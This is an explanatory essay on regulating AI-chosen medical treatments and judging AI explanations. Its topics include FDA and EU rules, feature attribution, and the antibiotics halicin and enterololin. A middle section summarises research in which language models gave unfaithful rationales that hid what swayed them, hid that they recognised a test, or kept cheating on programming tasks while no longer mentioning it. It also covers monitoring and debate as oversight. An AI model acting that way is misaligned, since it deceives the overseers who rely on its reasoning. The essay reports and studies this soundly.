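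Gottesman and colleagues also warned about confounding. If doctors give more fluid to patients who look worse in ways the records leave out, such as mottled skin, the extra fluid will look harmful. Software that learned from those records would recommend less fluid whether or not that helped. The same bias would affect the evaluation, so the software could score well despite the mistake. In another 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues examined the system's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned an optimal treatment.

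The later CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid would not save many lives by itself, but it does not refute the system, which adjusts doses to each patient.

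No randomised trial of the AI Clinician appears to have reported results. In 2022 Festor and colleagues checked how often it recommended certain dangerous doses and retrained it to avoid them, but they also used only past records. The evidence so far justifies a randomised trial but falls well short of what approval based on patient outcomes would need.

### The American test of independent review

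In the United States, software that recommends treatment is generally a medical device regulated by the FDA. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a genetic sequence. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

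To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It does not meet the condition, partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced its recommendation.

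If a program fails the test, FDA oversees it as a device. Under American law, reviewable reasons are thus a way to avoid this regulation, and a developer who cannot offer them can still try to bring the program to market by showing that it is safe and effective. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a randomised trial, so a treatment policy could become available on weaker evidence of benefit than a drug would need.

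Software like that in all three cases would fall outside the exemption. FDA lists a calculator that tells patients how much insulin to take with a meal as a device, because patients use it and the decision is urgent. A sepsis dosing system would also fall outside the exemption because its decisions are urgent, and FDA considers that a professional with little time cannot properly review a recommendation. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that reads a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved drugs is also a device. The algorithm behind intismeran designs a new product instead of recommending an existing one, so FDA would presumably examine it as part of the vaccine's manufacturing process.

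FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that under the earlier version, exempt software could offer only a list of options. FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but Covington (2026), another law firm, considers FDA's overall approach to such decisions unchanged. These changes do little for opaque programs, because a doctor must still be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

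### Approving updates in advance

Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a device must make a new submission to FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new submission.

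An insulin company might plan to retrain its algorithm every year and release a new version only if, in a simulation of several hundred patients, time in the target glucose range did not fall and time with low glucose did not rise. Nobody would have to explain what the retraining had changed, so the plan would depend on the quality of its tests. Those tests are fairly good for insulin. In 2008 FDA accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin systems. No simulator for sepsis is as trusted, and a plan that tested new versions on past patient records would have the same weakness as the original evaluation.

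These plans are for devices. For a vaccine like intismeran, a company could ask FDA to agree to a comparability protocol, which specifies in advance how the company will show that a manufacturing change has not made the product worse. If the change is to the choice of neoantigens, it is harder to say what the protocol should measure. Laboratory tests can show that the new mRNA is pure and has the intended sequence, but not that the new choice protects patients as well as the old one.

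### Judging software by its competence

Generative AI is harder to test because a system that accepts free text can receive an almost unlimited variety of inputs. In August 2026, FDA's device center published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October.

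The paper suggests assessing a system's competence much as medicine assesses doctors. According to MedTech Dive, the model is physicians' mix of exams, supervision and public reporting. A developer would first test the system against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes. Monitoring would continue after the system went on sale. The amount of evidence would depend on how serious a wrong output could be and on how far the system directs or takes action, from displaying a risk score to prescribing medication by itself.

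Benchmarks seem a poor substitute for a trial when software chooses treatments, though they could help decide which systems to test in one. Medical boards do license doctors whose reasoning they cannot inspect, after testing them on a sample of cases. But an exam predicts a doctor's performance partly because people who can answer the hard questions rarely fail the easy ones. An AI system may do well on the exam and then make a mistake that no medical student would make. A faulty model may also make the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's errors affect that doctor's own patients.

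FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This might be reasonable for insulin, because sensors would reveal many problems within days. But if a vaccine is meant to prevent a recurrence years later, many more people would receive it before monitoring could show whether it worked. Katten (2026) notes that manufacturers who build devices on another company's general-purpose model may have to monitor that model as well as their own, since a change to it could alter a device's treatment policy even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

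### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places software that informs treatment decisions in a higher risk class if a mistake could cause death or irreversible harm. Systems that both measure and treat, such as automated insulin delivery, are in the highest class. An independent organisation called a notified body must review the evidence before a manufacturer can sell the device. The regulation requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, but not an explanation of each recommendation.

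The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside review. Developers must make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that describe its accuracy and known risks. People must also be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, watching for automation bias, and overriding or stopping it. No one can approve an insulin dose every five minutes, so oversight of such a device has to mean alarms and a way to take over. The Act does not require anyone to be able to state the model's reasons, though a notified body might doubt that doctors can interpret a sepsis dose that comes without reasons.

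These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply to them directly. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026.

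The Act's rules on updates resemble American law. If the developer planned a change in advance and the notified body assessed it at the start, the change is not a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

EMA regulates the medicine itself, and its 2024 reflection paper discusses AI that selects patients, sets individual doses, designs new variants of a product or picks one from a library of variants made in advance. EMA considers both the patient risk and the regulatory impact high if the official product information refers doctors to such a system to decide whom to treat or how much to give. It wants companies to define which dosing changes a regulator must assess before anyone puts them into practice. Doctors should receive guidance they can apply critically, and a fallback treatment in case the system fails. The fallback is particularly useful when doctors cannot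 see how the system chooses a dose, because they cannot work out what it would have recommended.

### When a locked algorithm can be approved on outcomes

The case for approving a locked algorithm based on its outcomes is strongest for insulin. The version sold can be the same one tested in the trial, errors appear quickly, and each user's records can reveal harm that is hidden in the average. A regulator would lose little by approving an opaque insulin controller that had done well in a trial like Control-IQ's, if the trial included the kinds of people who would use it and the pump limited how much insulin the software could deliver.

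The vaccine also has a good case. Its outcome takes years to appear, but a large placebo-controlled trial has measured it, and the software can choose only among fragments of the patient's own tumour proteins. A poor choice would most likely produce a vaccine that did little, although an immune reaction against healthy tissue is possible. The AI Clinician gets no quick feedback and has not been tested in a trial, and a wrong dose can kill. It would need a randomised trial large enough to measure its effect on deaths, with separate results for the patients whose recommended doses differed most from ordinary practice.

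An update does not cancel all of the old evidence. Suppose software chooses one treatment per patient, and a new version changes the choice for 10% of them. The trial of the old version still applies to the other 90%, because they get exactly the treatment they would have had before. The change in the average outcome is

share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of the change on them

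If the new choices leave each of those patients 40 points worse off, the average falls by 4 points. A policy that used to produce an average gain of 7.5 points would still produce 3.5, so anyone who monitored only whether patients did better on average than under usual care might not notice that the update had harmed one patient in ten.

By the same arithmetic, investigators can test an update efficiently by running both versions on each new patient and randomising only the patients on whom the versions disagree. If they disagree on one patient in ten, enrolling everyone would dilute the difference tenfold and require about 100 times as many patients. Investigators would have to run the software on ten people for each one they enrol, but this takes little work if the data are already in the medical record.

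This shortcut works less well for intismeran. A new ranking might replace a few neoantigens in almost every patient's vaccine, so the old trial would apply exactly to hardly anyone. The new vaccines would probably work about as well, since most of their contents would be the same, but this is inferred from biology rather than shown in a trial. If the company replaced most of the 34 neoantigens, a regulator would have good reason to ask for new patient data, perhaps starting with whether the vaccine still produces T cells that recognise its targets.

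Software that keeps learning during use is even harder to approve, because no version lasts long enough for anyone to test it. A developer could let the system learn in the background and release its changes only as numbered, locked versions. Hospitals could then keep the version tested in the trial and go back to it if patients began to do worse.

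## Whether an AI system's explanation counts as evidence

When nobody can follow how an AI system chose a drug or dose, the company may offer an explanation generated by that system or another program. The explanation could be a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. It could also be a language model's account of its reasons in ordinary prose, or a biological hypothesis that a laboratory can test, such as "this molecule blocks enzyme X".

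A written rationale often mixes feature attributions, which are claims about the model, with biological hypotheses about the body. Proof that a model relied on one part of a molecule would not show that this part kills bacteria.

### How a feature attribution is calculated

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a molecule will damage the liver from two features: whether it contains a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) and whether it dissolves easily in fat. It predicts a risk of 2% for a molecule with neither feature, 4% with only the nitro group, 6% with only fat solubility, and 20% with both. A company wants to know why its molecule, which has both, scored 20%.

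The two features reinforce each other, so the nitro group's contribution depends on when it enters the calculation. It adds 2 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second. SHAP, one of the techniques EMA recommends, averages over every possible order:

nitro group's share = ½ × [(4 − 2) + (20 − 6)] = 8 points

The same calculation gives fat solubility 10 points, and the two shares add up to the 18-point difference between 2% and 20%. Other methods give different numbers for the same molecule.

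| Method | Nitro group | Fat solubility |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to a molecule with neither | 2 points | 4 points |
| Remove the feature from a molecule with both | 14 points | 16 points |
| Average over both orders (SHAP) | 8 points | 10 points |

Each row is a correct description of the model, but for a slightly different question. A reviewer who saw only the first row might think the nitro group hardly mattered, even though removing it would lower the predicted risk from 20% to 6%.

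Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. It may also have to run the model on inputs that could not exist. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models that analyse tissue slides. A program can test whether a patch of the slide matters by covering it with a solid colour, but real tissue never looks like that, so the model's output may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary slides.

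### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to an expert and faithful if it describes what produced the output. Innani and colleagues test these properties separately. To check faithfulness, they would hide the region that an explanation highlights and see whether the prediction changes. To check plausibility, they would ask pathologists whether they would use that region themselves.

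Suppose a model has learned to recognise cancer from pen marks that one hospital's pathologists leave at the edge of a slide. A faithful explanation would highlight the pen marks, which would look absurd to experts and expose the fault. An explanation that highlighted the tumour would reassure them, even though it was false. Asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible can therefore favour the false one.

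Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a hypothesis about what a part of a model does, together with evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. By this definition, a feature attribution is at most a piece of evidence. They fully explain PREDICT, a formula that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease, but they stress that a completely explained model can still be wrong.

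In an influential 2021 critique in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that a heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced a model's output, but not which feature of that area mattered. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to a patch of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for. They concluded that explanations of a model's output can help developers find its faults, but that doctors should not rely on them when deciding about individual patients, and that thorough testing is a better reason for trust.

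A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, supports this concern. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw an AI model's predictions for some of the patients, including predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model treated anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have alerted them that a model was relying on the wrong things.

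Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). These results do not rule out a modest benefit. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped them use the heat maps. But a company could not cite these results as evidence that explanations will protect patients from a faulty model.

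More recent work shows that the choice of explanation method can change which model seems more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three neural networks to recognise lung diseases on chest X-rays, with almost equal accuracy. They then measured how much the heat map for each image overlapped before and after a final round of training, where 1 means that the highlighted areas were identical. With a method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 seemed the most stable network, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another method, Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 scored 0.64 and DenseNet201 scored 0.69. A company that wanted to present InceptionV3 as stable could report only the LayerCAM result.

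Elangovan and Ting measured how stable the maps are, but a stable map can still be wrong. They also cite earlier studies that tested whether maps highlight the right place. In one, all seven methods did much worse than radiologists at locating the abnormality on a chest X-ray. Another found that some methods mostly traced the edges of objects in the image, regardless of what the network had learned.

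Medical experts now insist less on explanations of this kind. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered it essential that AI tests in cancer perform well and have evidence of working in new settings, but rated explainability as only recommended. Innani and colleagues would ask for stronger explanations when the stakes are high, such as when a model predicts which patients will respond to a treatment.

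### What written reasons leave out

A language model's written reasons are easier to read than a table of scores, and they can describe an argument instead of a list of features. But they can also omit what led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave a model worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). This made the model more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when (A) was wrong, and it then wrote a plausible argument for its choice. The researchers checked 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

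Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful accounts were on average longer than its faithful ones, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

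Both companies have since released much stronger models, to which those percentages do not apply, but the general problem remains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out a drug's likely target without writing anything down, any explanation it writes afterwards may not be a record of how it did so.

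Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written steps. A regulator could therefore put more weight on reasoning if the developer showed that the model's answers got much worse without it. However, many systems that propose molecules give each one a score and no written reasons. A language model asked to explain the score would be guessing about a different system.

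Some researchers try to avoid the problem by reading a model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to do this. One turns the numbers inside a model into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have carried much of the information in those numbers. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

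The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to understand. A false statement might survive if it helped the second model reconstruct the numbers, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic uses monitors built on it in production, but he judged that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and the team now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

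These tools were built to find out what a model is doing, which matters a great deal if the model might be deceiving people. They have a narrower use in drug approval. If a translation shows that a model internally represents a molecule as blocking a potassium channel, a laboratory would know to test for that effect, but the model could be wrong about the molecule.

### Why accurate predictions cannot certify an explanation

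An AI system's record of correctly predicting the results of many trials may not be a good reason to believe its explanation of why the drugs work, though a company might argue that it is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for doubt. The paper is mainly about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but its argument applies equally to drugs.

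Let o stand for everything that anyone has observed, such as who took a pill and who died, and z for the hidden mechanism. An explanation adds a claim q about how likely each mechanism is, given the observations:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

For any observation, the probabilities in q add up to 1, so summing the right-hand side over all possible mechanisms gives p(o), whichever q we chose. Every explanation of this form therefore fits the observations equally well.

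Two AI systems might give different explanations for why the imaginary heart failure pill cuts deaths by a third, one attributing it to relaxed blood vessels and the other to slower scarring of the heart muscle. If both explanations predict the same number of deaths in every group of patients, a trial that counts deaths cannot provide evidence for one over the other, however large it is. An AI system could be designed to prefer the simpler explanation, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that this preference does not show that the explanation is true.

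For the same reason, a drug's success in a randomised trial does not confirm the AI system's explanation of why it works. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about diagnostic software for doctors. A trial may show that patients do better when doctors use the software, but that does not validate its explanations.

Scientists can respond by observing something new. If the pill relaxes blood vessels, it should lower blood pressure within hours. If it prevents scarring, heart scans should start to differ after some months. The two explanations predict the same effect on deaths but different results for these measurements, so o now includes data that can distinguish between them. Mukundan and colleagues agree that new kinds of measurement can resolve the ambiguity, as can suitable study designs or well-justified assumptions, but they say that more data of the same kind cannot.

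The reply is right, but it means that an AI system's explanation cannot replace laboratory work. The explanation becomes credible only when someone does the experiment, and the experiment would be equally good evidence if a student had suggested it. New experiments also leave some ambiguity about how a treatment works. If the pill does lower blood pressure, it might act through the kidneys, the nerves or the blood vessels.

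A regulator does not need to remove all of this ambiguity. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed action is justified under every explanation that remains possible. If all the remaining explanations of the heart failure pill imply that it is safe with warfarin, the regulator can write that part of the label without choosing between them. If one implies that the pill weakens clotting, it would be worth paying for an experiment to test that explanation.

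### Halicin and enterololin

Two antibiotics show how this works in practice. Scientists found one with AI and used AI to explain the other. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The network learned to predict from a molecule's structure whether the molecule would stop the bacteria from growing. They then used the network to score a library of 6,111 molecules that other researchers had studied for human diseases.

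Of the 99 top-scoring molecules the researchers tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules. They chose one of the 51 for further study because it looked unlike known antibiotics and another model predicted low toxicity. Its original developers had investigated it as a diabetes drug, and Stokes and colleagues renamed it halicin.

The network had been trained only on whether bacteria grew, so its prediction did not explain how halicin killed them. The researchers first tried to breed resistant bacteria, whose mutations might have revealed the target, but none appeared in 30 days. They then looked at gene activity and found that genes for swimming had become less active. Earlier studies had found the same change in bacteria that lose the energy stored across their membranes. Part of that energy is a difference in acidity between the inside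 and outside of the cell, so the team guessed that halicin destroys this difference.

The researchers tested this hypothesis in several ways. Halicin became weaker in less acidic surroundings, as the hypothesis implied. It dimmed a fluorescent dye that responds to the membrane's electrical charge, whereas a drug that breaks the membrane open made the dye brighter. Halicin also weakened tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the acidity difference to enter bacteria, and strengthened kanamycin, which enters mainly by means of the electrical charge. Any one of these results could have another explanation, but it is harder to find another explanation for all of them. None of the tests required knowing why the network had given halicin a high score.

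Later work has left halicin's mechanism less settled than the first experiments suggested. In *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) exposed another bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, to low doses for 90 days, after which it took eight times as much halicin to stop it from growing. The resistant bacteria had 18 mutations that altered proteins, including proteins involved in making other proteins, transporting substances and processing nitro compounds. *E. coli* with genes for resistance to sulfonamides, an old class of antibiotics, were also less sensitive to halicin, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drugs may act in similar ways. These findings do not refute the earlier explanation, since bacteria can resist a drug without changing its target. The study also found that rats absorbed little halicin from the gut, so it may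 be more useful for intestinal infections than for others.

AI helped find the target of the antibiotic enterololin, rather than the drug itself. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues found the drug through ordinary laboratory screening of 10,747 molecules against a type of *E. coli* that infects people who have inflammatory bowel disease. Finding the target would normally take years of experiments, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, so the team used DiffDock, a generative AI model that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins. Its predictions pointed to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps move fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

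Jon Stokes, who led the research, said that researchers cannot assume such models are right, but that the prediction took the guesswork out of the next steps (ContagionLive, 2025). To test the prediction, the team bred resistant bacteria and found that the mutations were mostly in *lolC* and *lolE*, two of the genes for the predicted proteins.

Finding mutations in those two genes is strong evidence for the prediction because *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and the mutations would have been unlikely to fall in those two if the prediction had been wrong. Suppose the prediction began with a 20% chance of being right. If such mutations would appear 60% of the time when it was right and 1% when it was wrong, finding them would raise the chance to about 94%. The AI system's reasons affect only the initial 20%, and a record of accurate predictions could justify a higher starting figure.

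McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* says that AI predicted exactly how the drug works, which slightly overstates the evidence. The mutations support the AI's choice of protein complex, but other experiments would have to confirm precisely how the molecule fits into it. Existing knowledge also helped with the prediction. In 2023 the same laboratory had reported abaucin, an antibiotic for a different bacterium. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a neural network selected abaucin, and that researchers used resistant mutants and gene activity to trace its effect to the same pathway. A molecule that acts on an unfamiliar protein would be harder to explain.

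Knowing how an antibiotic kills bacteria also doesn't show how it affects people. Earlier researchers had studied both halicin and enterololin as inhibitors of human enzymes. Enterololin was known to block Bub1, which helps human cells divide. It had low toxicity in a laboratory test on human cells, but a toxicologist would want to investigate its effect on Bub1 before a trial. An explanation that mentioned only LolCDE would not have given them a reason to do so. In October 2025 the team expected that enterololin could be ready for clinical trials within three years.

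### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An AI system's knowledge may sometimes become less opaque because people learn it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

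Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated positions along a good line of play from positions along a worse one. They kept a direction only if it seemed new, because it described AlphaZero's own games better than human games, and if another program could learn it. To test whether it could be learned, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

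Four leading grandmasters attempted chess positions that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, studied its moves in those positions, and then attempted new positions that used the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With only four players, practice or luck might account for some of the gain, but the result is still good evidence that experts can learn from a machine something that no person taught it.

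The grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a stated principle. A medicinal chemist who studied an AI system's choices might similarly become better at spotting promising molecules without being able to tell a regulator why they were promising. Nobody could then check the drug's rationale, despite the chemist's skill. Feedback in chess is also fast and cheap, since a strong program can grade a move in seconds, whereas a chemist might wait years to learn whether a molecule helps patients.

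### Supervising the process or the outcome

AI safety researchers face a similar choice when they train models. They can reward a model for a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or for each sound step, which is called process supervision. Approving a drug based on a trial resembles outcome supervision, while requiring a mechanism is partly an attempt to supervise the process.

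Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems in 2022. Both led to correct final answers about equally often. But among solutions with correct answers, up to 14.0% contained faulty reasoning when the researchers supervised only outcomes, compared with 3.4% when they also used feedback on the steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. A model trained on people's ratings of each step picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers.

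Process supervision, which rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, works well in mathematics because a person can tell whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. A network that scores molecules produces no written steps to check. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, rewarding it for reasoning that looks good can make that reasoning misleading. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. A regulator that rewarded companies for persuasive AI rationales might encourage them to train models to write persuasively.

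Researchers have also studied how to get a model to report the information it has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond with a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, but the people would see nothing wrong.

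The developers could train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions about what the system has learned, rewarding answers that match what people can verify. The resulting reporter might accurately translate what the system has learned, or it might predict what a person looking at the camera would conclude. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can see the truth, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Mukundan and colleagues' argument about two mechanisms therefore also applies to the two kinds of reporter.

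A reporter for drug safety would have the same problem. If a company trained it on old drugs whose side effects toxicologists already understand, it might learn to predict what a toxicologist would say. Such a reporter would be useful, but it would not report a new drug's danger if the AI system had detected it and toxicologists would miss it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training strategies and found a possible way for each to fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so a strategy they rejected might still work most of the time.

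### Whether a second AI system can check the first

People who cannot evaluate an AI system's explanation might ask another AI system to criticise it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

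The debaters in that experiment could quote the story. Software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts they did not have to take on trust. In a debate about how a drug works, the equivalent would be access to the original laboratory data. If both systems relied only on published papers that were wrong about a protein, neither would have a reason to object.

Shared mistakes are a serious weakness of using several AI models to check an explanation, because developers train many models on similar data. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of false explanations. Both will miss about 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% if the other also misses half of the explanations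 that one misses. A company could reduce the overlap by using checkers with different designs and training data, but it would have to measure how often they fail together.

One way to measure how often false explanations get past every checker is to test the checkers on explanations already known to be true or false. These could include discarded theories about old drugs, although a model may have learned from its training data that those theories were discarded. Unpublished results would make a fairer test. A company could give ten checkers 100 unpublished mechanisms, half of them false, and count how many of the false ones all ten accepted.

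Even a very good checker would mostly show that an explanation is consistent with what scientists already know, and several incompatible explanations may pass that test. A second AI system could do more by looking for an experiment where the remaining explanations predict different results, such as the measurements of blood pressure and scarring for the heart failure pill. People could then run the experiment without trusting either system.

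## Oversight before and after approval

Even a correct explanation of how a drug works may not cover every harm it can cause. Some harms appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug, or after years of use, so approval trials often miss them. If nobody knows how the drug works, regulators also have fewer clues about what to watch for.

### What approval trials miss

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of patients, the chance that all 1,500 escape it is

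(1 − p)^1,500

This chance falls to 5% when the true rate is about one in 500, so investigators can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. If a million people later took this drug, as many as 2,000 could have liver failure. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If n people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

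The figure of 1,500 comes from the ICH standard for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), the American edition of that standard, also calls for 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. If none of 100 patients suffers a particular serious harm during a year of treatment, that harm could still affect up to 3% of patients in their first year. FDA does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. In a sample of 84 new medicines for long-term use, 17 did not meet the one-year standard.

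The rule of three works best for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug, because doctors will suspect the drug after a single case. Heart attacks also happen without the drug, so investigators have to compare rates between people who take it and people who don't. To have a 90% chance of detecting that a drug doubles a risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, they would need more than 31,000 people in each group.

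Troglitazone, a diabetes pill, passed its trials and then caused liver failure. NIDDK's *LiverTox*, a US government reference on drugs that injure the liver, gives its history. In the trials, 1.9% of patients on the drug had blood levels of liver enzymes at least three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6% on placebo. These levels often returned to normal even when patients kept taking the drug, though a few developed jaundice. The FDA approved troglitazone in 1997, and reports of liver failure soon followed. The drug left the market in 2000.

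FDA staff later examined 94 reported cases. *Troglitazone-induced liver failure* (Graham, Green and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the drug caused liver failure in one of every 600 to 1,500 patients who took it for 26 months. About 2,500 people had taken it in early trials. By the rule of three, a trial of that size with no liver failure would still allow a rate as high as one in 830, and few trial patients took the drug for close to 26 months.

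Scientists thought they knew how troglitazone lowered blood sugar, but this did not help them predict that it would damage the liver, and they still do not know how it does so.

### Where to look for an unexpected harm

In other cases, knowing the mechanism has helped a great deal. In 1997 doctors reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken the diet pill fenfluramine with another drug, phentermine. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* reports that later studies confirmed the link and found similar damage in people taking pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Researchers traced the damage to a protein called the 5-HT2B receptor. According to *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*, all the drugs known to damage valves in this way activate it. Doctors could then be wary of any drug that strongly activated the receptor, even before valve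 damage appeared in its users.

Chemists could also avoid the 5-HT2B receptor. *Cardiovascular Risks and Benefits of Medications Used for Weight Loss* describes lorcaserin, a later diet pill that binds more than 100 times as strongly to a related receptor found mostly in the brain as it does to 5-HT2B. A laboratory can run the same binding test on an unexplained molecule, but only because scientists already know that 5-HT2B is dangerous. Before 1997, investigators testing a diet pill had little reason to scan participants' heart valves.

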